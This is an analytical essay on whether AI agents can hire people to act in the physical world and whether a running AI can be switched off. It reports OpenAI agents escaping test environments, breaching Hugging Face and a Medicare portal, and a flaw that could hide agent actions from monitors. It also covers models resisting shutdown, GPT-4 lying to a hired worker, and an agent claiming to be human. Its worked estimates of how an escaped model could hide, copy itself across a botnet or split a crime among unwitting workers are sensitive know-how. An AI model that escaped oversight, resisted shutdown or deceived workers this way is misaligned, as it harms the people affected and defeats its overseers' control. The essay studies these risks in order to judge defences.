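The case closest to a success with a practical purpose is a beer delivery. Semafor, citing a WIRED report, said that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was low and paid a person to bring more. If the agent spotted the shortage and arranged the purchase without being told to, it completed every step from noticing the need to getting the beer delivered. But Semafor does not explain how the agent knew about the beer or whether an organiser approved the payment. If a member of staff told the agent that beer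 was low, its contribution was much smaller.

The listing that Mehta and Deshkumar present as a complete route from software to the physical world has a similar weakness. An agent called "Clawdia" asked for somebody to bring a cold drink to the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30, and Mehta and Deshkumar see no sign that a human reviewed the request. However, the longer quotation in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) shows that the person waiting for the drink was the agent's user, David, who must have known about the plan if he meant to be there. Neither paper establishes that the drink was delivered.

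In March 2026 an agent named Klawfman offered $270 for someone to free a lobster and film the release. Futurism reports that a content creator, Karim Vazquez, did the job but complained that after two days' work nobody had paid him. The people running the agent said they had sent the money. They also admitted that the agent could not see videos or photographs, so they told it what had happened, including that a clip of the actual release was missing.

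Once somebody agrees to do a task, an agent still has difficulty checking the work. It can't look at the lobster as an employer in the room could, so it depends on what the worker sends. This helps explain why 37.1% of the listings in the May audit asked for photographs and 30.9% asked for proof of identity. A photograph can be old or faked, and hiring a second person to check costs more and brings in somebody else who might ask questions. Klawfman's blindness was a fault of that agent more than a general limit, since newer models can often interpret images, but no model can inspect what the worker leaves out of the photograph.

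### Vending machines, a shop and a café

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests agents in real businesses, began Project Vend in 2025 by giving an agent a small shop to run in Anthropic's office. The agent, a version of Claude named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesalers.

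The shop did have a physical effect, because Anthropic's employees received snacks and metal cubes, but Andon Labs supplied nearly all the labour by prior arrangement. In about a month the shop's net worth fell from around $1,000 to less than $800. Anthropic reports that Claudius failed to take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, sold cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. Claudius also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

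The later versions had mixed results. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded the AI running a vending machine in their office to give away the machine's entire stock, as Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* recounts. Anthropic's follow-up, published in December 2025, described better results at its offices with newer models and better record-keeping tools. In that phase, Claudius responded to a report of shoplifting by offering an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius had no authority to hire.

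In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent named Luna. Luna, which also runs on Claude, got a $100,000 budget and a company credit card. The rent is $7,500 a month for three years, or $270,000 in all, according to Observer.

Luna decorated and staffed the shop largely by hiring strangers. It found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. It also advertised on the jobs site Indeed, interviewed applicants and hired two people. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves.

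The painters are better evidence than anything on RentAHuman that an AI agent can affect the physical world. They were tradespeople with no particular interest in AI, and they painted the walls as an ordinary job. The account comes from Andon Labs, which benefits when its agent looks capable, but there is little reason to doubt it because the models of 2026 can easily find a painter online and agree a price by phone.

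Humans handled the tasks that required a legal person. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits, and is the legal employer of both workers, whose pay it guarantees. This supports the earlier point that an AI has to use somebody else's legal identity. The two employees could take the job without trusting a program, because a company with a bank account was responsible for paying them. An agent without such a company would have more trouble persuading people to work for it, and those who agreed might be less careful about what they were willing to do.

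Luna made frequent mistakes in running the shop. It scheduled nobody for the opening day and had to call in a new employee at the last minute. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle. By late April the shop had lost about $13,000. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even, which looks low because rent alone takes about half of that and the rest has to cover stock and two people's wages. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGATE reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was still losing money fast.

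Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, argues that the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs. If that's right, its losses are a kind of advertising expense, and an agent that had to support itself could not keep running at a loss. The agent still affected the physical world, because the painters and attendants did their work whether or not the shop sold anything.

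In August one of Luna's employees lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. The worker received repeated warnings and extra training over several months, according to HRKatha (2026). Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Saying that an AI fired the worker therefore overstates Luna's role. Luna's forgetting the policy also matters for larger schemes, because an agent that loses track of its own rules will struggle to direct people for months at a time.

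Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. When the café needed a barista, its lead agent posted the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made an offer, according to Fortune (2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of some of Mona's later decisions. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf in view of customers.

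The suppliers delivered the eggs and tomatoes without any trouble, but the baristas knew that the café could not cook them. Besides doing physical work, the human staff caught errors that the agent had no way of seeing. An agent that hid its purpose from its staff would lose this help, because people cannot catch such errors without knowing what a job is for.

### Two gatherings, one of them unintended

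The AI Village is a public project in which several language models, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work towards goals set by human organisers. In 2025 the organisers asked the models to write a story and get 100 people to celebrate it in person. Twenty-three people came to the event in Dolores Park, San Francisco, on 18 June. The park was free to use and the guests were not paid. A human volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, ran the event on site.

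The models caused a gathering that would not otherwise have happened, though it drew less than a quarter of the intended crowd. The guests knew that AIs had organised it, and that was probably the attraction for many of them. The event is therefore much weaker evidence that a model could draw a crowd while hiding its role, or for a cause that people did not find amusing.

A far larger crowd gathered because of a mistaken listing on a website that earned money from advertising. On 31 October 2024, thousands of people lined O'Connell Street in Dublin for a Halloween parade that nobody had organised, and the police had to ask them to disperse. Early reports blamed AI, but the site's owner, Nazir Ali, told WIRED that his team used AI to help with its writing and that a person had posted the listing in error.

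That account comes from someone with an obvious interest in it, although blaming his own staff was unlikely to make him look better. If it is true, AI only helped with the writing, and no agent made any decisions. In that case, the parade shows only that a plausible page can draw a crowd if a search engine ranks it well and people share it. Nobody had to be paid, or persuaded individually as in the persuasion experiments. An agent could publish such a page. But the crowd went home within hours, and a false event that people expect to be fun will not get them to do anything difficult or suspicious.

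### Whether workers can tell who employs them, and why

In February, workers on RentAHuman had almost no way to tell whether a listing came from a person or an AI agent. The site labelled 300 of the 303 listings as coming from a human, including all 99 that arrived through programmatic channels. Display names did not help, because posters could change them, so a person could use the name "Claude" and a program could use "User". A worker may therefore mistake an agent for a human, or believe an AI is acting autonomously when a person is writing every message as a joke or for publicity.

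People recruited by an AI agent can ask whether they are dealing with a human. Felix Johnson, who answered Luna's advert, asked whether he would ever speak to a human, and the agent told him he would not. Another applicant apologised that the interviewer's camera was off, and Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. In both cases the applicant had to bring up the subject, because Luna did not always tell people at the start that it was an AI. GPT-4 lied to the TaskRabbit worker, so whether people get an honest answer depends on the model and its instructions.

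A worker who knows that the employer is an AI may still not know what the work is for. Joshua Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent could divide a crime into small jobs, each legal and harmless on its own, and give them to different people. One worker might hire a van and another might drive it somewhere, without either knowing that the van is for a bank robbery. English law calls such a person an innocent agent and treats whoever directed them as the one who committed the crime. Krook illustrates this with an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, suspecting nothing, passed it to their child. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife.

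Here software replaces the person at the top, and the law cannot convict software. Krook thinks nobody might be liable if the user only asked the agent to make money and the workers suspected nothing. He proposes stricter rules for users, developers and workers. Making workers liable for risks that are common knowledge would give them a reason to ask questions, but it would also punish the people who know the least about the plan.

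Krook's claim about what agents can do now is less well supported than his legal analysis. He writes that fairly simple agents can already commit physical crimes through hired people, but his main evidence is that RentAHuman exists, and he calls it a prototype. (He also credits the site to Matt Schlicht, which conflicts with Liteplo's own pages.) Neither audit found a completed physical crime that an agent had organised, but neither included a way to look for one.

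Dividing a plan makes it harder to recognise, but every extra job is another step that can fail. At the February median price, hiring two people for each of five jobs, so that each has a backup, would cost only $250. If each worker were 90% reliable and their failures were unrelated, the backups would raise the plan's chance of success from 59% to 95%. But 90% seems very optimistic for a site where almost every place was unfilled. Doubling the number of workers also doubles the number of people who might become suspicious, and somebody still has to bring the van, the driver and the keys together.

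When an agent devises a plan and divides it among people, possibly no human ever knows the whole of it. Workers in ordinary jobs often don't know the larger aim either, and a human criminal can divide up a plan in the same way, but a human mastermind knows the plan and may confess or lose their nerve.

Model providers and hiring sites may be better placed than the workers to see this information. An agent's requests pass through the model provider's computers unless it runs on an open-weight model. RentAHuman can see every listing from one account, even if the account changes its name, which is how Mehta and Deshkumar connected the 20 listings from "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". They also tried seven simple screening rules on the February listings. The rules flagged 52, of which they judged only one harmless. They wrote the rules after reading the same listings, so the rules would do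 worse on new ones, and an agent could avoid them by rewording its requests or spreading them over several sites. But in February the site did not appear to be screening listings at all, and a request for up to a hundred new email accounts stayed up.

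## Whether a running AI program can be switched off

A program stops when its computer stops, and computers need electricity to run. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) mentioned turning off the power as a way for people to keep machines under control. Engineers rarely need to cut the power, because they can end the program, disconnect the network, or cancel the password that lets the program reach other machines.

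The switch-off claim needs more than a working switch, though. For a shutdown to end an AI's effects as well as its calculations, all of these must hold:

1. Somebody notices what the program is doing while there is still time to act.
2. They know which computers it is running on.
3. They have the authority to stop those computers, or can quickly reach someone who does.
4. That person is willing to stop them.
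5. No copy is running somewhere else.
6. People can reverse whatever the program has already set going.

The last condition can fail by itself, as it did with the kettle order, because a courier keeps driving after the agent that placed the order stops running.

### What makes a program hard to unplug

Whether people notice a problem in time to switch a program off depends on how fast the program works and how visible its work is. If it gains influence slowly and visibly, people have months to react. A fast program might finish before anyone has decided what to do, even if its work is visible throughout. People can also know exactly how much a program controls without noticing that it is using that control badly. Researchers cannot yet reliably determine a large model's aims from its weights, and good behavior in some situations does not guarantee good behavior in others.

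Finding the right computer to switch off is harder than it sounds because companies work to make important software difficult to interrupt. Engineers treat any single part whose failure would bring down a service as a design flaw, so they run the same program on several machines, often at several sites, and plan for somebody unplugging one of them. A successful AI product will therefore have this protection whether or not the AI has any interest in surviving.

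As people come to depend on a program, it becomes harder to find someone who is authorized and willing to switch it off. If a hospital schedules its operations with an AI, stopping the AI hurts patients and staff, who have good reason to object. The "we" in "we could always just turn it off" then includes people who disagree about whether to do it. Someone who wanted to keep the program running could make stopping it harder with lawsuits or a publicity campaign, and an AI with access to weapons or other people's computers could threaten to use them.

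Copying a program makes nearly all the conditions for switching it off harder to meet. Each copy has to be found, and may be in another country, on a computer with a different owner. Copies that make further copies can multiply until they run out of hardware, as computer worms have done.

Owners can make a program hard to stop, even if it doesn't resist, by building in backups and encouraging people to rely on it, both of which are good for business. In laboratory experiments, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, though how often they do so depends heavily on the experimenters' instructions.

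### Whether a large model could hide on a laptop

People sometimes picture an escaped AI hiding on somebody's laptop. Whether it could do so depends mainly on how much memory its weights need.

Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Suppose each takes up 4 bits, a low precision that saves memory at some cost in quality. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights take up

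1.05 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 billion bytes, or 525 GB.

One common type of data-centre processor has 80 GB of memory. The model's 525 GB of weights therefore need seven of these processors, and the model needs further memory for the text it is working on. A standard server holds eight processors and can draw about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as three or four kettles boiling continuously.

A laptop with 32 GB of memory can hold at most 64 billion parameters at the same precision, about a sixteenth of Mistral Large 4. The real limit is lower because the laptop's other software needs memory too.

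The owner could keep the weights on the laptop's disk and read them in as needed, but the model would run very slowly. At 7 GB a second, which is fast for a disk, reading all 525 GB takes 75 seconds, and a model that uses all its weights must read them again for every fragment of a word it writes. A reply of 300 fragments would take more than six hours. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each fragment. If a model used a twentieth of them, the same reply would take about 19 minutes, which is still too slow for a phone call.

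A model of this size therefore needs a server that somebody has bought or rented. Renting one requires payment and usually a name. This makes the model easier to stop, because there are far fewer such servers than laptops and the companies that rent them out can cut off a customer remotely. But the server running the model could be hard to pick out among thousands of identical ones. The data centre's owner can see who is paying and how much power each server draws, but not necessarily what it is computing.

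Storing the model is much easier than running it. The 525 GB would fit on a pocket-sized drive and take about 70 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Stopping the server doesn't delete stored copies, and anyone who has one can start the model again on other hardware.

Smaller models do run on home computers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. The estimate is more than a year old and relies on standard tests, where small models may do better than on long practical jobs. If it still holds, an ability that now requires a server's memory will probably be available on a gaming computer in about a year. Cutting off rented servers will then no longer remove that ability, although the best models of the day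 will still need a data centre.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents tested most of these conditions. The company was training and evaluating unreleased models in environments meant to keep them off the internet, and the models got out several times.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Outside chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 11–13 July | 20 September |
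| What the agents reached | Non-public statistics and file names | Servers, passwords and some private data | A public chatbot |
| When OpenAI noticed | August | 19–20 July | About 15 minutes later |
| What OpenAI stopped | Probably nothing, as the agent had finished | The evaluation, then some training for two weeks | The run, then its most advanced training for 11 days |
| Reported physical effect | None | None | None |

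The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a security alert on 19 July led staff to begin shutting down the evaluation, and that on 20 July they linked the evaluation's agents to the intrusion. By then the main attack had been over for about a week.

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. It did not need OpenAI to switch the agents off, and it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. The Ukrainian engineers who restored power by hand also ended an attack without reaching the attacker's computer. But this kind of defence protects only the systems where it is used. From 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network,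 and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of its research computers.

An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent with unauthorised internet access much earlier, in late May. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service and it went down. Staff repaired it and restarted the evaluations, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again. The leaders handling the July outage did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Noticing a problem helps only if someone with the authority to stop the program hears about it, and in a large company that can take weeks.

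OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since it had good monitors in July but was not running them on this evaluation. But it has also improved its monitoring since studying the attack, and an attack is easier to catch after studying it.

Once OpenAI knew, it had no trouble shutting down the main model by deactivating it, encrypting it and restricting access to it. Shutting it down could not undo the agents' copying of some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and deleting the public copy would not remove the data from the computer of anyone who had already downloaded it.

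The Medicare breach was less serious, but OpenAI took much longer to notice it. An agent researching medical spending for an internal test entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between about four and five in the morning Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed the agency in charge on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, 84 days after the breach.

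According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent saw no personal data, and the portal holds none. OpenAI told reporters that it spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Emailing the Australian government on the day OpenAI found the breach would not have stopped the agent, which had finished nearly eight weeks earlier. Even a perfect off switch doesn't help if an agent finishes its work in an hour and nobody sees it happening.

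### Two and a half hours on 20 September

By the end of August, OpenAI had changed its rules. It now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify a blog post's author and sent questions to a public chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* gives the timings from OpenAI's report. Monitoring software detected the contact after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours.

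OpenAI staff halted the training run by hand after an automatic stop that should have ended it sooner did not work as intended, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI halts training after AI model bypasses restrictions*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) said in its headline that the "kill switch failed", which fairly describes the automatic stop, but the manual one worked.

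OpenAI noticed this escape far sooner than the earlier ones. A person then looked at the problem for roughly two hours before the run ended, so most of the delay came after detection. Faster detection would have saved at most a quarter of an hour. A working automatic stop would have saved much more, as would a reviewer who followed the 30-minute rule, if OpenAI's system had rated the alert severe enough for the rule to apply. Mediafax reports that the system had rated some similar escapes as less severe than it should have. OpenAI also found that it had misread some alerts, taking an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that the agent had not got out, even though it had.

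OpenAI then stopped far more than the one run. Micah Carroll, who leads part of its safety work, wrote that "all inference", meaning all running of trained models, "for our most capable models remains stopped" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). This was the company's second pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The model that had reached the chatbot will not go back into training.

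The two pauses support the claim that a running AI program can be switched off. OpenAI, a leading developer, twice halted some of its most valuable work, and nothing in its accounts suggests that its models kept running elsewhere. Conditions for a shutdown were close to ideal, because the company owned the computers, controlled the weights and could give the order itself.

Before resuming frontier AI training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through flaws it says it has since fixed. It found no route that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards,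 though the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Outsiders may also be the first to notice a program misbehaving. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about it when he wrote.

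Nobody knows how many such episodes there have been. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging at least 80 incidents, of which OpenAI had made 27 public. No court has tested the allegations. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures are hard to compare because "incident" can mean anything from an agent getting round a news site's paywall to one breaking into a company.

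The lack of reported physical effects is only mildly reassuring, because the agents were trying to get test answers and statistics, which they could do without affecting anything physical. As far as anyone has reported, they never tried to cause physical harm, so nobody had to stop them. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack on Hugging Face about a week after it happened, which is enough time for goods ordered online to be delivered.

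### Stopping a program that people want

OpenAI's July response delayed its research, at what the company called significant cost, but left its products available. The response is therefore weak evidence of how a company would behave if it had to stop a program used by millions of people.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a chatbot prone to flattery, from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it introduced a successor. Users demanded it back, which surprised the company's researchers, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. Within days OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers.

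Yudkowsky and Soares point out that GPT-4o was not trying to recruit supporters, and ask what a capable AI could achieve if it tried to win a following. The episode partly supports them. OpenAI gave up little by bringing back a chatbot that subscribers liked, and the company would presumably have refused if GPT-4o had been breaking into hospitals. The users' success was also temporary, because OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when few of them still chose it.

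It would be harder to decide whether to switch off a program that hospitals and employers rely on and that experts think has, say, a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Stopping it would certainly cause immediate disruption, people would disagree about the danger, and the program would become harder to do without each month it was used. Whoever had to decide would be under pressure to wait for better evidence, which might come only after the damage had begun.

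Organisations can make that decision easier by staying able to work without the program, as the Ukrainian electricity companies could work without their computers. A hospital that keeps an older scheduling system and practises using it can turn its AI off for a week on suspicion alone. If it has dismissed everyone who knew the old system, it may have to keep the AI running even if the suspicion grows much stronger.

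## Removing software that has spread to many machines

OpenAI could stop its agents in September because it owned the computers they ran on. When a program has spread to machines owned by thousands of other people, somebody has to clean every machine or find a way to disable all the copies at the same time. Security researchers and police have tried both against malicious software since 1988, with very uneven results.

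| Program | Computers infected | Who acted | How long it took | What remained or returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | Up to 6,000 | University computer experts | About two days | Little, at most sites |
| Conficker (2008) | 4.6 to 15 million | Microsoft, other companies, internet registries | Nearly a year to contain | 1.7 million infections at the end of 2011 |
| GameOver Zeus (2014) | 500,000 to 1 million | Police in several countries, companies | A weekend, after long preparation | A new version within six weeks |
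| WannaCry (2017) | 200,000 to 300,000 | One researcher | About seven hours | Altered versions, still spreading in 2019 |
| Emotet (2021) | About 1.6 million | Authorities in eight countries | Days, after nearly two years of preparation | A new version ten months later |

GameOver Zeus, Emotet and Conficker each formed a botnet, a group of infected computers that a remote operator controls. The counts of infected computers are estimates because nobody can inspect every computer.

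### Worms with a single weakness

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which at the time linked just over 60,000 computers. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says the worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 of them within hours. Most sites had removed it after two days, largely thanks to university computer experts. The worm got in through two flaws in common software and through weak passwords, so a site that fixed these could clean its computers and keep them clean. Keith Bostic of Berkeley and Gene Spafford of Purdue helped send out patches early the next morning, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris Worm is*.

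People noticed the worm quickly because it kept reinfecting the same computers until they became very slow. GAO found no apparent permanent damage, but thought the worm could have caused a great deal with a few changes to its code. Some sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also kept them from receiving the repairs sent by email.

WannaCry, which broke out on 12 May 2017, encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded payment. It disrupted factories and hospitals, including many in England, where the health service cancelled thousands of appointments. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the name in the code and registered it for about $11. He meant only to track the infection, but registering the name largely stopped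 the outbreak.

Registering WannaCry's kill-switch domain did not recover files the worm had already encrypted. The domain also had to stay online, and other criminals flooded it with traffic to try to restart the worm. Within days, versions appeared that ignored the domain. One variant halted production at several factories of the chipmaker TSMC in August 2018, after staff connected a new machine without scanning it. A year later, the security company Sophos was still blocking more than four million attempted infections a month, although the part that encrypts files no longer worked in most surviving versions.

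Hutchins found the switch by accident, and defenders can't count on the next program having one. Such mistakes may be fairly common, though, because a worm's author can hardly test it at full scale before releasing it. Another mistake made ZionSiphon delete itself.

### Cutting off the operator

Conficker began spreading in November 2008 among Windows computers that lacked a recent patch. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of domain names and checked some of them for instructions. The operator therefore needed no fixed address and could register any one of the names and wait for machines to check it.

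Defenders therefore had to register or block the names first. A later version, Conficker C, generated 50,000 names a day, and each machine tried 500 of them. If defenders missed one name in a thousand, an operator who registered all 50 missed names could have reached about 39% of the machines that day (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). SecurityWeek reports that the names were spread across the registries of 103 countries and territories, which generally had no formal relationship with ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. Local laws sometimes hindered blocking them. ICANN (2010) describes a containment effort of nearly a year.

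The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security paid for, judged that the defenders' greatest achievement was keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet, but that their effort to clean the infected computers failed. Microsoft's offer of a $250,000 reward did not lead to the author.

The number of computers Conficker infected is still uncertain. The defenders counted 4.6 million internet addresses, but Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* explains that a person who uses several connections may be counted more than once, while a whole company may share one address. Reports from the time put the total at 7 to 15 million. According to Dark Reading (2012), about 6.5 million computers had the worm when defenders shut down its control network, and 1.7 million had it at the end of 2011. Around 2015 the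 figure was still nearly a million. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference, and owners were removing Conficker more slowly than they were replacing computers that ran Windows XP.

The neglected machines mattered less than one might expect from their number, because Conficker did little without instructions from its operators. The machines could still infect others, and a computer that nobody has patched for six years is also vulnerable to other malware.

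GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, was harder to cut off. Its infected computers passed instructions to one another, so police had no central server to seize. Researchers estimated that it had infected 500,000 to one million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States (Hunton, 2014). Investigators sent the infected computers false addresses that led to a server a US court had authorised. The takeover began on 30 May 2014, according to the Shadowserver Foundation (2014), a security nonprofit that took part.

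In a speech the following Monday, an official of the US Department of Justice (2014) said that the operation had freed more than 300,000 computers over the weekend. The FBI and its partners had worked around the clock from command posts in the United States and The Hague while the criminals tried to retake the network. GameOver Zeus is therefore the best of the five cases for judging how a takedown goes when an intelligent opponent fights back. The defenders won, but they had months to prepare and chose when to act.

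By July, all or nearly all the active machines were out of the criminals' control, according to Help Net Security's *DoJ provides update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker disruption*. Owners and internet providers had cleaned only about a third of them. *Feds declare big win over Cryptolocker ransomware* reports that new malware was already circulating when officials claimed victory over the original. US prosecutors had charged the alleged administrator, Evgeniy Bogachev, but could not arrest him in Russia.

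In the Emotet operation, police also removed the program from the infected computers. Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. British investigators and their foreign partners spent nearly two years mapping its infrastructure before the authorities took over several hundred servers in January 2021, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight countries that took part. After the takeover, the infected computers began contacting servers that police controlled, and German police used Emotet's own update mechanism to send them a file that uninstalled the program that April.

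The owners did not have to do anything, or even know that their machines were infected. Yet Emotet returned in November, when another criminal botnet began installing a new version. Police had arrested some of the people involved, but enough remained free to rebuild it.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

A large AI model is poorly suited to spreading as a worm. The WannaCry worm was under 4 MB, while the weights of Mistral Large 4 are 525 GB, more than 130,000 times as large. On a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, WannaCry takes less than two seconds to send, while the weights take nearly two and a half days. WannaCry could also run on almost any unpatched Windows computer it reached, whereas the model needs a large server.

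A botnet could in principle divide one model among many home computers, with each holding a slice of the weights. Volunteers have run large models over the internet this way. If each computer provided 16 GB of memory, Mistral Large 4 would need 33 of them. To generate each token (a word or part of a word), all 33 would have to run in turn. At a twentieth of a second per step, a 300-token reply would take just over eight minutes. The botnet would also need spare computers, because if each were available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 33 would be available at once only 18% of the time.

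A program that takes eight minutes to write an email is slow, but it could still write fraudulent emails overnight. A botnet of 1.7 million computers, Conficker's size at the end of 2011, would have room for about 50,000 copies of the program if every machine could spare 16 GB of memory. Many couldn't, and owners would be more likely to notice a program that used that much than one that used a few megabytes.

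Renting proper servers is simpler and leaves better records. If a suitable server costs $20 an hour, running one copy continuously costs about $14,600 a month, and running a thousand costs $14.6 million. One copy can work on many tasks at once, so an AI would not need a server for each task. Investigators can follow the payments. An AI could use stolen cards or break into a company's servers instead, but the cardholder or the company will eventually see the bill. Moving the weights is also conspicuous, at least from a network that doesn't normally send out hundreds of gigabytes.

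The UK AI Security Institute found that models' success rate on the component tasks of self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but it judged that they were still unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world.

An agent can avoid the size problem by using a model that a company runs elsewhere, because the rest of the agent may take up only a few megabytes. In July 2025 Ukraine's incident-response team described malware called LameHug that got its commands this way, from an open-weight model available through Hugging Face. Such a program could spread as easily as a worm, but if the company running the model cut off the agent's account, every copy would lose the ability to plan at once, much as Conficker's machines stopped receiving orders. The agent could open accounts with several providers, and then all of them would have to cut it off.

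Open-weight models are harder to withdraw than any of the five malicious programs because people around the world have downloaded them and want to keep them. Emotet's victims were presumably glad to be rid of it, but a company that has built its customer service on an open-weight model would object if police uninstalled it, and could lawfully keep a backup. Conficker remained for years on computers whose owners had merely neglected to remove it, so recalling every copy of a popular model is unrealistic.

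Most of the downloaded copies are harmless because they are stored on disks or doing the jobs their owners gave them. A spreading AI agent would need running copies with tools and money, which are much easier to find than stored files. The number of downloads is therefore a poor measure of how hard it would be to stop one agent. But with so many copies available, nobody could prevent a determined person from starting another.

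The malware record is least reassuring about cutting off the operator. Defenders could leave millions of computers infected with Conficker because the worm itself decided almost nothing. If each copy carried a capable model, it could choose its next action without orders, so arresting the operator would achieve little. Severing the connections between copies would make them worse at working together but would not stop them from acting. The copies could also replace a domain name or repair a flaw after defenders had found it, which took people days or weeks with WannaCry and GameOver Zeus.

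### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do if a rogue AI were running all over the world. Vermeer assumes an extreme case, in which the AI can keep going without human maintainers and is an imminent, large-scale threat to people. He considers only measures that might work globally, at short notice and without other countries' help, and leaves out local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre.

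The most destructive of these is to detonate nuclear warheads in space to wreck the computers the AI runs on. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which may permanently damage the small components connected to it.

But the buildings around those computers give some protection. Metal siding without windows weakens the field tenfold, which would leave 50 volts in the same antenna. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Each warhead produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. He therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere needs time to recover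 between detonations, and a fast program might use that time to move.

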